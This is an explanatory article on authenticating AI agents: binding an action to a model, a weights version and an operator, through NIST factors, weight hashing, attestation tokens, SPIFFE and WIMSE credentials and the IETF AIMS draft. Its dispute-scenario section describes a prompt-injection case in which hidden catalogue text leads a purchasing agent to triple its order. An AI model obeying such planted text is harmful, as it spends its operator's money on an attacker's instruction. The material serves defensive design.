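# Authentication factors for AI agents: binding an action to a model, a weights version and an operator

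## Authentication factors and the parts of an AI agent

In authentication, a computer system checks that a party asking for access is the party it claims to be. For people, the check draws on three kinds of evidence, called factors: something the person knows, such as a password; something the person has, such as a device that holds a cryptographic key; and something the person is, such as a fingerprint. Strong schemes also check that the person is present and intends to log in.

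AI agents now log in too. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide which steps a task needs and then carries them out, for example by searching a catalogue and placing an order. The recipient may want to know which program sent the order, which model chose it, and which organisation will pay if it was a mistake. The authentication factors used for people are a reasonable starting point for these questions, though each one changes when software logs in.

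### How a person logs in

A purchasing manager at a clinic orders supplies from a wholesaler's website. To log in, the manager enters a username and plugs a security key, a small USB device, into a laptop. The website sends the device a long random number. After the manager enters a PIN and touches the device, it signs the number and the website's address with a private key that never leaves the device. The website checks the signature against the public key it stored when the manager enrolled the device, then opens the session. The PIN is something the manager knows, and the device is something the manager has. A fingerprint sensor on the device could replace the PIN.

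The most detailed public rules for such logins come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) counts factors by type, so a password plus a PIN is still one factor. Mixing types should prevent one theft from yielding both factors. For example, a fake email can capture a PIN but not the user's device. The guidelines exclude questions such as the name of a first pet. They count a biometric, such as a fingerprint or face, only alongside a physical device, because a bodily trait is not a secret. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the companion volume SP 800-63B-4, the sensor may accept a stranger at most once in 10,000 comparisons and should reject the right person less than 5% of the time.

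The same volume grades logins on three authentication assurance levels. The table follows the summary in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One | Two | Two |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Recommended; the service must offer it | Required |
| Replay resistance | Not required | Required | Required |
| Proof of intent | Not required | Recommended | Required |
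| Key that software can copy out | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Longest time before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours |

Phishing resistance means that the protocol itself stops the person from giving a usable reply to an impostor. In the clinic's login, the device signs the website's address, so a signature obtained by a fake site does not work at the real one. A six-digit code typed by hand is not phishing-resistant, because the fake site can pass it along. A non-exportable key is one that protected hardware creates, stores and uses without letting other software read it. Passkeys synchronised between phone and laptop do not qualify, since synchronising a key means copying it. Intent means that the person responds to each request, typically by pressing a button. NIST's reason is that malware on the laptop should not be able to use the key without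 the person's knowledge, so the highest level is partly designed to keep software from logging in by itself.

The guidelines cover people only. Temoshok and colleagues define a natural person as "a real-life human being, not synthetic or artificial". They note that the subject of a login can in general be a device or a piece of software, but they restrict the word "subject" to natural persons. The topics they do not explicitly address include machine-to-machine authentication and access to programming interfaces on someone's behalf, both of which agents do routinely. The guidelines already left out machine-to-machine logins in 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Remote authentication guidelines updated for a mobile world* (2013). The next major revision took a broader title partly so that later editions could cover devices and machines, according to NIST's *Change Log*, but the 2025 edition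 still does not cover them.

An agent therefore cannot officially reach level 3, which is used here only for comparison. NIST has taken up agents separately. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), left open for public comment what strong authentication for an agent would consist of and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By late October, NIST had published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on the subject.

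### The cryptographic vocabulary

Six terms recur in everything that follows, and one order for 400 boxes of gloves can illustrate them all.

A **hash function** turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash or work back from a hash to a file. Changing "400 boxes" to "4,000 boxes" in an order produces a completely different hash. A hash therefore identifies one exact piece of content, whether an order or the hundreds of gigabytes that make up a language model.

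A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The clinic signs the order with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that exactly these words were signed with that private key. A **certificate** is a short document that links the public key to the clinic's name, signed by a certificate authority, a party the wholesaler already trusts.

A signature alone does not prevent replay, because someone who recorded the signed order could send it again and the signature would still be valid. The usual remedy is a **nonce**, a number that the protocol never uses twice with the same key. If the wholesaler sends a fresh nonce and requires the signature to cover it, a replayed order fails because its signature covers an old nonce.

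A **bearer credential** works for whoever holds a copy, as a banknote does. The commonest example is an API key, a long string that a program sends along with each request. If the string leaks, the finder can order gloves. Theft of such credentials is enough of a problem that NIST (2026) issued final guidelines in September on keeping identity and access tokens away from attackers. The alternative is **proof of possession**, where the sender shows control of a private key by signing something fresh and never sends the key itself. In symbols, the wholesaler sends a nonce *n*, and the sender returns

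*s* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ H(*order*)),

where *sk* is the private key, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The wholesaler accepts if Verify(*pk*, *n* ‖ H(*order*), *s*) is true for the public key *pk*. An eavesdropper who copies *s* gains nothing, because the next nonce will differ.

The equation has no term for who or what caused the key to sign. That gap is tolerable when a person carries the key and has to touch it to sign, but several programs and at least two companies may be involved in producing a single signature from an agent.

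### Taking an agent apart

Suppose the clinic hands the ordering to an agent. The purchasing manager tells it to keep examination gloves in stock, and one night it orders 400 boxes from the wholesaler. "The agent did it" refers to several separate things.

| Part | What it is | In the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person or system that gives the agent its task | The purchasing manager |
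| Agent process | The program that calls the model, holds the connections and carries out tool calls (requests to outside services) | A program in the clinic's cloud account |
| Model | The trained network that computes text from text; a *weights version* is one exact set of its parameters, identified by a hash of the files | A commercial language model |
| Inference server | The software and machine that load the weights and compute the model's outputs | A machine that the model's developer rents |
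| Host | The company that owns or runs the hardware | A cloud company |
| Operator | The organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does | The clinic |
| Relying party | The service that receives the request and must decide whether to accept it | The wholesaler's ordering system |

In a small installation, one party fills more than one of these roles. A clinic that ran an open model on its own machine would be both operator and host. In the commercial arrangement shown here, the operator and host are separate, and different hosts may even run the agent process and the inference server.

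The most important distinction is between the agent process and the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) shows it in a simple diagram. The document is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and its authors come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta. The agent is in the middle of the diagram as a "workload", the industry's word for a running program. The language model has a separate box above it, and tools and services have another to the right. Here are the draft's six steps applied to the gloves.

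1. The manager gives the agent process its instruction.
2. The agent process sends the model the available context: the instruction, the stock figures, a description of the wholesaler's ordering service.
3. The model returns text proposing an order for 400 boxes.
4. The agent process sends that order to the wholesaler.
5. The wholesaler returns a confirmation, which the agent process may pass to the model as new context, repeating steps 2 to 5 until the task is finished.
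6. The agent process reports back to the manager.

The wholesaler takes part only in steps 4 and 5 and never exchanges a message with the model. In this design the model is another outside service, and the agent process has to authenticate itself to the model just as it does to the wholesaler. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid the model any access to the agent's credentials, so that it cannot leak them in response to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

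That is sound security practice, but it complicates tracing the order, because the name and the key belong to the agent process. If an engineer at the clinic edits one line of configuration so that step 2 goes to a cheaper model, the next order reaches the wholesaler under the same name, with an equally valid signature, and nothing in the exchange looks different. Securing the process's credentials more carefully would not identify the model.

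Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of about 80 sources. A credential for a running program, they write, "authenticates the container and not the content". They separate four things that people tend to lump together: the trained model, the configured agent, the running program, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. The configured agent, which has no row in the table above, consists of the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the agent's persona and the tools it may use. Two agents can share a weights version and behave quite differently because their prompts differ. A complete explanation of the 400 boxes would therefore have to include the system prompt, which a hash of the weights does not cover.

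### Carrying the factors over to software

People working on agent identity disagree about how much of the human authentication scheme applies to agents. Kasselman and colleagues hold that agents are workloads and that existing standards mostly suffice. A post on the NIST cybersecurity blog leans toward this view, describing many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. Otsuka and colleagues argue that relaxing or extending human systems will not work and that the infrastructure needs a new design. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different parts of the agent in mind. Naming and authenticating a running program is an old problem with working solutions. The new problem is establishing which model chose an action and how that model was configured, and most of what Otsuka and colleagues say about copying and unpredictability concerns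 this problem.

**Knowledge**, for an agent, is a secret stored in a file, in the machine's memory or, if the operator is careless, in the text that the model reads. Such a secret can be harder to guess than a human password. NIST asks for at least 15 characters when a password is the only factor, because people choose guessable ones, whereas a program can store a long random string. But the secret is also easier to steal. An attacker has to trick a person into giving up a password, but needs only read access to a disk to copy a program's secret, and the original stays where it was. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they are bearer credentials, are usually long-lived and do not identify who is using them. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities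 in their own right.

Storage also defeats the purpose of using two factors. If the clinic's agent has a security key with a PIN, the PIN ends up in a file on the server that the key is plugged into, so an intruder who controls the server can use both. A person can keep the factors separate by memorizing the PIN and carrying the key, but most of what a program knows or has is data on one machine.

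**Possession** carries over to agents best of the three factors, as a key held in hardware. NIST's test for a non-exportable key concerns the chip, which does not release the key no matter who requests it. The chip prevents copying but not misuse. A manager who loses a security key will notice by the next morning, but an intruder on the clinic's server can have the chip sign a hundred orders without removing it. The chip is also tied to a machine, which may run many programs and may belong to the host rather than the clinic. The factor therefore shows possession by a machine, and something else has to connect that machine to one agent process. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware protection where it is available but do not require it, so a valid agent credential does not by itself show that a chip holds the key.

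**"Something it is"** could mean two things for an AI agent. One is a measurement, which is a hash of the program's code or of the model's weights. The other is a statistical fingerprint, made by sending the model a set of chosen prompts and comparing its answers with those the expected model gives. A measurement is exact, and changing one parameter among billions changes it. A statistical fingerprint is closer to a real biometric, with a threshold and two error rates. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, because the software usually picks among likely words at random. One answer is therefore weak evidence of which model produced it, though a large sample may be much stronger evidence.

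Both translations fail when a model is copied. NIST allows a fingerprint sensor to confuse two people once in 10,000 tries, but two copies of the same weights correctly match every time because the files are identical. If someone steals the weights and runs them in another country, the stolen copy has every "inherent" trait of the original. Every copy also has the same hash, so the hash can't single out one copy the way a fingerprint singles out a person. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that two deployments of the same weights have one identity at the level of the model, and that telling running copies apart requires a tie to hardware.

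A measurement is not a secret either, since anyone who has seen the hash of a popular model can send it to the wholesaler. A fingerprint sensor reads the finger directly, but the wholesaler has no sensor inside a distant data centre. It has to rely on a component there to measure the model and sign the result, a process called attestation. NIST accepts a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator, and almost the same rule applies to a model's measurement.

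A human login also relies on **presence**, which is not one of the three factors. When the manager touches the security key, that one touch shows that somebody is responding now, that this person is next to the device, and that a human wants the login to happen. With an agent, these three facts need not be true together.

The first is a live instance, meaning that a particular running copy is taking part in this exchange, not a recording of an earlier one. A signed nonce rules out a recording, but if ten copies of the agent process share one key, the signature does not show which of them answered. Session rules designed for people are little help here. At level 3, NIST recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity, which helps protect unattended laptops, but a program that checks stock levels every minute would never reach that limit.

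A known location is harder to interpret. NIST allows a service to treat an unexpected location or network address as a sign of fraud, but never as a substitute for a factor. Its example of a suspicious address is one belonging to a cloud service, which is the normal address for the clinic's agent. When the location is informative, the information is about the host's building and who can access the machines in it.

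Software cannot supply a person's presence by itself. A program can answer any prompt that another program sends, including one asking it to confirm its intent. WebAuthn, the web standard behind most security-key logins, has a flag that reports a touch, but a person has to touch the key. The purchasing manager can approve the glove order with the security key. That approval is evidence that the manager agreed to something at a certain moment, and its value as evidence depends on the text that the manager saw and signed. If the manager is asleep when the order goes out, the clinic instead needs a mandate, which is a statement signed in advance that limits the agent's credential to, for example, gloves from this wholesaler up to $2,000 a month.

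## What an action record has to prove

Suppose a water pump manufacturer runs an agent that buys components. At 2:14 one morning, the agent orders $38,000 of bearings and shaft seals through a supplier's API, the interface that lets other companies' programs place orders. Three weeks later, the manufacturer disputes the invoice because it never needed the parts, and the supplier asks what placed the order.

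The supplier's log contains the order, the time and a valid credential. How much more anyone can establish depends on where the model ran, so the example has two versions.

In **Case A**, the manufacturer uses an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameter files. It runs the model in a rented confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the cloud company's software. The manufacturer is the operator and the cloud company is the host.

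In **Case B**, the agent process runs in the manufacturer's cloud account and sends each prompt to a model through its developer's API. The developer keeps the weights private, chooses which machines run the model and returns only the output.

### The four claims

A full answer to the supplier makes four claims:

- Model: the order came from a particular model, such as a named release from a named developer.
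- Weights version: that model was running with one exact set of parameters.
- Operator: a particular organisation ran the agent and answers for it.
- Action: this very order, with these quantities and this price, came from that model and version, working for that operator.

Evidence for one claim does not prove the others. The manufacturer could run the right weights while an employee types the order by hand and sends it with the agent's key. The record would describe the agent accurately, but its claim that the agent produced the order would be false.

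The claims each party needs depend on the dispute. To collect the $38,000, the supplier mainly needs the operator and action claims. The manufacturer needs the model and version claims to find the fault or to argue that the model's developer should bear part of the loss.

In its February concept paper, NIST asks how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie an action to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. But the proposed project would begin with agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. To the supplier, the manufacturer's agent is roughly that kind of external agent.

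### Why a product name is too coarse

A model's name may not identify the model that ran, because a provider can redirect the name to a different version, even if the name includes a date. In 2025, Google told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the 03-25 version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)" and that they didn't need to do anything. One developer reported in a forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, that they had requested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 and received a reply with 05-06 in its "modelVersion" field. They had spent hours looking for the mistake in their own code. According to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well. Techzine reported a developer's complaint that existing prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable because they were now running on a different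 model.

To record the right model, the manufacturer would have had to log the name in Google's reply rather than the name it requested, and trust that Google had reported it accurately. A customer who chooses an alias ending in "latest" at least expects the model behind it to change, as it did for one of Google's aliases on March 6, 2026, according to the vendor ModelsLab.

A provider can change many things besides the snapshot without changing a model's name. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on verifiable hardware, warns that a provider could silently serve a quantised (lower-precision) copy, or shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take in) when traffic is heavy. Tinfoil sells a remedy, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

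| What changes | What it is | Does a hash of the weight files change? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The provider points the name at newer weights | Yes |
| Quantised copy | A copy with each parameter rounded to fewer bits, to save memory | Yes if the copy is a separate file; no if the server rounds while loading |
| Adapter | A small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model to a task | Only if the hash covers the adapter's file |
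| Tokenizer | The component that splits text into the numbered pieces the model reads | Only if the hash covers its file |
| Chat template | The layout that marks which text comes from the operator, the user or the model | Only if the hash covers its file |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions | No |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the server uses in picking each word | No |
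| Serving software | The code that routes requests and runs the computation | No |

A weights version therefore consists of the base parameter files plus any adapter files, at the precision in which they are stored. If those files are *f*₁ to *f*ₖ in a fixed order, one hash can identify the whole set:

*V* = H(H(*f*₁) ‖ H(*f*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*f*ₖ)).

The tokenizer, template, prompt and settings make up the configuration, which needs a second hash. A single hash for everything would change whenever the manufacturer edited its system prompt, and nobody could tell from it whether the weights had changed too. If two values of *V* match, the files are the same, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the parameters differ, because saving the same parameters in another file format also changes the hash.

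Two public failures at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show why the rest of the table matters. In August and early September 2025, some users got worse answers from Claude models whose names had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the causes. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted some output from three models, in one case from August 25 to September 2. A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so the quality of an answer depended partly on which machine received the request. A hash of the weights would most likely have stayed the same throughout, because the faults were outside the weights.

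The second failure was in the agent process. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in its coding agent and related products:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium.
- On March 26 it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.
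- On April 16 it added a length limit to the system prompt. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. It reported that its API was unaffected, so an agent that called the API directly, as in Case B, would not have been affected. An agent built with Anthropic's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, might have been.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, even though the company had full access to its own systems. Customers had less information. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. A signed record of the configuration at each request would have shown users that the effort setting changed on March 4 and the prompt on April 16, though it would not have measured quality.

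Status notices are a poor substitute for an action record. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, which listed three affected API components but included no cause in its first update. A customer reading it that morning could not tell whether the model was slower or its answers were worse.

### Who might lie

These failures were accidents or product decisions. A record meant for a dispute also has to withstand people who want it to be wrong. The table lists the claims that each party could falsify if they rested only on that party's word.

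| Party | Case A: open weights, rented machine | Case B: closed model, developer's API |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | All four | All four |
| Host | Model, version and action; also operator, if it can copy the agent's key | The same claims, depending on whether it hosts the agent process, the model or both |
| Model provider | Model, by publishing files that do not match their description | Model and version; also action, by denying or inventing an output |
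| Thief of credentials | Operator and action, plus any model name that the stolen key can sign | The same |
| Outsider who plants text | None | None |

The operator has the most opportunities to falsify the record, since it controls the agent process and usually the logs. If an employee ordered the wrong parts, the manufacturer might prefer to blame the model. It might also have promised the supplier that a well-tested model would place all orders, and then switched to a cheaper one. In Case B, it could present as evidence a genuine reply from the developer's API that belongs to a different conversation.

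In Case A, the model provider has no part in the order after the manufacturer downloads the files. In Case B, the provider is the only party that can see which weights produced the output, and it would save money by serving a smaller model.

A thief does not need to steal an agent's key. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to name individual running agents within OAuth, the standard by which services issue limited access tokens to programs. The draft relies on an attester, a service that vouches for each running agent, and McGuinness warns that anyone who can log in to the attester can obtain evidence for a key of their own. A thief with a stolen user account on the agent platform can therefore create new agents in that user's name.

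An action record can be accurate even when an outsider caused the action by planting text. Suppose someone hides a sentence in an online parts catalogue telling purchasing agents to triple their usual quantities, and an agent reads it and orders $38,000 of bearings. The record names the right model, weights version and operator, and the order really did come from them, so all four claims are true even though the order resulted from an attack. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about identity in general, noting that an attacker can inject a prompt or abuse an agent's tools without changing the underlying model. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text that the model read, or at least a hash that confirms a saved copy of it. NIST lists tracking prompts and data sources among its areas of interest.

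### Writing the claims down

The supplier's software needs the claims in a form it can process. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF standardised in April 2025, is a general format for signed statements about the state of a device or program. It has no fields specific to AI models, but *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes some. This draft is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expired on August 27, 2026. It is still a useful example because it gives the model and its hash separate fields.

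In Case A, suppose that the agent uses one model to plan purchases and another to read technical drawings. A simplified token could look like this:

```
nonce               the fresh number sent by the supplier
owner-id            a pseudonym for the manufacturer
submods
  "planner"
    ai-model-id     urn:dev:example.com:planner-v2
    ai-model-hash   [SHA-384, 9a8b…]
  "drawing-reader"
    ai-model-id     urn:dev:example.com:drawings-v1
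    ai-model-hash   [SHA-256, 5e4f…]
```

The "ai-model-id" field carries the model claim, a name that the model's owner should issue within a namespace it controls, such as one based on its web domain. The "ai-model-hash" field carries the version claim, recorded as a hash function and its result so the format still works if the function is replaced. EAT's "submods" mechanism nests one set of fields inside another, and each model gets its own entry. The hardware, the protected machine, the agent and each model can also be nested as layers signed by different companies. The supplier's verifier may pass each layer to a specialist verifier that has the trusted keys for it. If one layer fails, the supplier's verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy explicitly allows partial trust.

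Case B is different because the manufacturer has no files to hash. For proprietary weights behind an API, Messous and colleagues instead use an "ai-model-id" that the verifier can match against an endorsement, a signed statement from the provider. They do not specify what the endorsement should contain. If it covers only a product name, it has the same weakness as Google's dated alias. The provider could strengthen it by including a hash of the weights, which would keep the weights private. Tinfoil notes that customers can use the hash of a private model to check that they get the same model every time.

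The operator claim is weaker than it looks because "owner-id" identifies a "principal", which could mean the manufacturer, the employee who set the task or the agent platform's customer account. Messous and colleagues also recommend a pseudonym for privacy, so the supplier would need someone who can link the pseudonym to a company it can invoice. None of the proposed fields covers the action claim. The nonce shows that the token is fresh, but no field records the bearings, the seals or the $38,000. The fields also omit the system prompt, though the draft mentions prompts as a possible later addition.

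A field in a token is only as reliable as the process that measured it. If an engineer copies a published hash into a settings file while the agent uses a different model, the token can still have a valid signature and look the same as one from a protected machine that hashed the model files itself. Messous and colleagues address this by having a trusted layer beneath the agent, rather than the agent itself, report the hash. They recommend but do not require tying the fields to hardware where suitable hardware is available.

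The time of the measurement also matters. A February draft on workload identity from the IETF (2026) suggests that servers use this kind of evidence when deciding whether to issue or renew an agent's credential. That evidence could be out of date by the time of the order. McGuinness's draft has a similar limit. Its "agent_model" field gives the name and, optionally, the version of the main model configured for the agent. The agent may send individual steps to other models without making the field false, so a fallback model could have chosen the bearings. The platform must obtain fresh evidence if it changes the main model, but the server that issues the access tokens cannot detect a failure to do so.

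McGuinness distinguishes three sources for such a field: the agent platform, hardware, and a party independent of the platform. A service must not treat a platform's statement about its own model as independently verified. The draft deliberately defines no standard field for the kind of source, because McGuinness thinks the server that decides whom to trust should judge that. The supplier therefore has to find out who did the measuring, for example through its contract with the manufacturer, before it can rely on the model name in the token.

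## Giving the agent process an identity

The supplier's records start with the agent process because it sent the order at 2:14. Before anyone can connect a model or a set of weights to that process, it needs a name that other companies can check.

Large companies have had this problem with ordinary software for years. They run thousands of programs that start, stop and move between machines, and these programs have to authenticate to each other without a person typing a password. The usual solution is workload identity, which gives a running program a name and a short-lived credential based on where and how it runs. One common standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which Kasselman and colleagues call widely deployed and mature. SPIRE is the software that implements it.

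### How a program gets a name

Suppose the pump manufacturer runs its purchasing agent on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs over a group of machines. Each program is packaged with the files it needs in a container image. It runs under a service account, roughly a user account for software. SPIRE consists of a central server and a small daemon (a background program) on every machine. SPIRE calls the daemon an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.

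1. The daemon proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it can send a document in which Amazon identifies the virtual machine and signs the statement. On a physical machine, a security chip can sign instead.
2. The server checks this evidence, gives the daemon a credential of its own, and sends it the registration entries for that machine. An administrator has written these entries in advance. Each one pairs an identifier with a list of required properties, called selectors.
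3. The agent process connects to the daemon through a local socket and requests an identity. It presents no password or key.
4. The daemon gets the caller's process number from the operating system. From that number it looks up the user ID the process runs under and, through Kubernetes, its service account and the digest (hash) of its container image.
5. The daemon compares these properties with the registration entries. If the process has every property on an entry's list, it qualifies for that entry's identifier. If no entry matches, it gets nothing.
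6. The process receives a credential signed by the server, and the daemon replaces it before it expires.

A simple registration entry for the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
identifier   spiffe://pumps.example/ns/purchasing/sa/parts-buyer
selectors    k8s:ns:purchasing
             k8s:sa:parts-buyer
```

The first part of the identifier, "pumps.example", is the trust domain, the set of programs whose names one authority issues. The rest is a path that the manufacturer chooses. Here it repeats the two selectors, which are a Kubernetes namespace (a named section of the cluster) called "purchasing" and a service account called "parts-buyer".

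The main advantage over an API key is that nobody has to put a secret in a file before the program starts. The process still holds a private key afterwards, in ordinary memory unless the operator adds hardware protection.

The scheme still depends on several parties being honest. The cloud company vouches for the machine in step 1, so a dishonest cloud company could get a false machine admitted. An intruder with full control of a machine can obtain the identity of any program registered to run there. The manufacturer writes the entries and can give the name "parts-buyer" to any program it likes, so a supplier who accepts the identifier is relying on the manufacturer's statement about its own software.

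### Which credentials a thief could reuse

The same identifier can appear in three kinds of credential. An X.509 certificate is the kind websites use. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short signed text made of named fields. A Workload Identity Token (WIT) is a newer type of JWT that includes a public key.

| | X.509 certificate | SPIFFE's ordinary JWT | WIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the program's public key | Yes | No | Yes |
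| Bearer credential | No | Yes | No |
| How the sender proves possession of the key | Signs while opening the encrypted connection | Does not | Signs a separate proof or the request itself |
| Identity survives a proxy that ends the encrypted connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lifetime | One hour (SPIRE's default) | Five minutes (SPIRE's default) | Hours (recommended) |

Only the ordinary JWT is a bearer credential, so anyone who finds one in a log can use it until it expires, though only at the service listed as its audience.

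The certificate avoids this, but it may not reach the system the agent is calling. The agent process proves possession of its key while setting up a connection with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Many companies put their systems behind a gateway that ends this connection and opens a second one inside. The supplier's gateway would receive the agent's certificate, but the ordering system behind it would be connected only to the gateway. The WIT is meant for such cases.

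### One token for the name and one for the request

The WIT comes from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, define the token and forbid its use as a bearer credential. The sender must always add proof of possession. One form of it is a second token, the Workload Proof Token, which the agent process signs for a particular request. For the 2:14 order, the pair might contain:

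```
Workload Identity Token, signed by the manufacturer's identity server
  sub   spiffe://pumps.example/ns/purchasing/sa/parts-buyer
  exp   03:00
  cnf   the agent process's public key

Workload Proof Token, signed by the agent process
  aud   https://orders.supplier.example
  exp   02:16
  jti   a unique number for this proof
  wth   the hash of the identity token
```

Call the identity token *W* and the proof token *P*. The supplier already has the identity server's public key *pk*ₛ, and it reads the agent process's public key *pk*ₐ from *W*. It checks that

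Verify(*pk*ₛ, *W*) and Verify(*pk*ₐ, *P*) are both true, and that *wth* = H(*W*).

It also checks that neither token has expired, that the audience is the supplier itself, and that it has not seen the number in "jti" before. The hash in "wth" prevents anyone from attaching the proof to a different identity token.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the identity token last for hours, since the agent process uses it for many requests, and that the proof last for minutes. A stolen identity token is useless on its own. Someone who captures both the token and a proof can replay them for a few minutes if the supplier doesn't track the unique numbers. Someone who also steals the private key can impersonate the agent until the identity token expires, because such tokens are generally hard to revoke.

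None of the proof token's four fields above contains a hash of the order. Campbell and colleagues warn that a system in the middle can try to change whatever the proof does not protect, so a compromised gateway might change 40 bearings to 400 and leave both signatures valid. In WIMSE's alternative, the agent process signs the HTTP request itself. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the parts it must sign include a digest of the content, so the supplier would notice the change. A manufacturer that wants evidence of what it ordered should probably choose this version.

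The supplier also needs the manufacturer's public key before the first order. It can't fetch the key from an address inside the token, because then anyone could set up an identity server and vouch for themselves. Campbell and colleagues require the two sides to exchange this information securely by another route. That is easy inside one company but takes work for a supplier with thousands of customers. At the IETF's July 2026 meeting, two members of the group proposed a standard way for a trust domain to publish its details, according to the minutes.

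The certificate is the more mature option for now. Campbell and colleagues' July draft lists it as widely used in SPIFFE and in production at two vendors, Defakto Security and Teleport. The WIT was in beta in SPIFFE, in alpha at Defakto and still at the research stage at Teleport. The proof token was further behind. Its authors told the July meeting that they hoped to finish by November, and people were still discussing version 02 on the group's mailing list in September (IETF, 2026).

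### The AIMS draft

Kasselman and colleagues combine these pieces into a model for AI agents, which they call an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is a stack of functions, not a product or protocol. It starts with the identifier and continues through credentials, provisioning (issuing and renewing the credentials), authentication, authorization and monitoring. Policy and compliance apply to every layer.

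The draft treats an agent as a workload and requires it to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier. To follow the draft, the pump manufacturer would also have to replace any static API key it uses to authenticate to the supplier and keep credentials away from the model.

A single stable identifier makes logs easier to follow, but it can make people easier to track. Heather Flanagan, an identity consultant who reported on the IETF's November meeting, worries that services could link a person's activities through their agents' identifiers. A factory's purchasing agent reveals little about anyone's private life, but Flanagan points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that an agent that looks for a new job or manages a medical condition could reveal a lot.

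Provisioning is the part of AIMS that matters most for tracing a model. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the identity system can check the agent's software and surroundings, which the draft calls posture assessment. The evidence can include software measurements, configuration and attestation from protected hardware. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier it gets and how long the credential lasts. A strict operator could therefore refuse a credential to an agent with an unapproved model.

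The AIMS draft does not require any particular check, form of evidence or verifier. A single signal may be enough where the risk is low, and the possible signals include an operator's own assertion. Attestation was a separate building block in Kasselman and colleagues' slides from March 2026, but in the July version it is one optional input to provisioning. Two agents can therefore both follow AIMS even if one has a hardware-backed measurement behind its name and the other has only an administrator's assertion.

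#### Status after the November meeting

Six individuals proposed the draft, and the WIMSE group has since adopted it. By September 9, 2026, the IETF's page for the original draft by Kasselman and colleagues listed draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. The group now controls the text, but adoption does not make AIMS a standard.

AIMS was still in progress after IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes it as current work in the WIMSE group, alongside two unrelated proposals for agent authorization that are both called AAuth. A company that builds to AIMS now should expect details to change.

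#### The dispute over definitions

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from the drafters' side, describes the problem as "an assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. New proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and other basics that already worked at large scale.

Critics in the group mostly agreed the problem was worth solving. At an online meeting in June, Yaron Sheffer, who co-wrote the WIMSE credentials draft, supported the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He asked whether WIMSE could handle agents on its own or needed OAuth for critical parts. Pieter Kasselman, the lead author, replied that organisations often have several authorization systems and that the draft should leave room for them, though the authors could make it more specific. Justin Richer, who chairs the group with Kasselman, asked what it looks like when "your agent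 looks like a workload", according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

The July minutes record sharper objections to the definitions. One participant, Hank, did not support the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. Another, Andrew, asked whether the authors could separate "agent" from "workload". Arndt Schwenkschuster supported the draft but wanted crisper definitions. Later, Pam said that not all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count as one.

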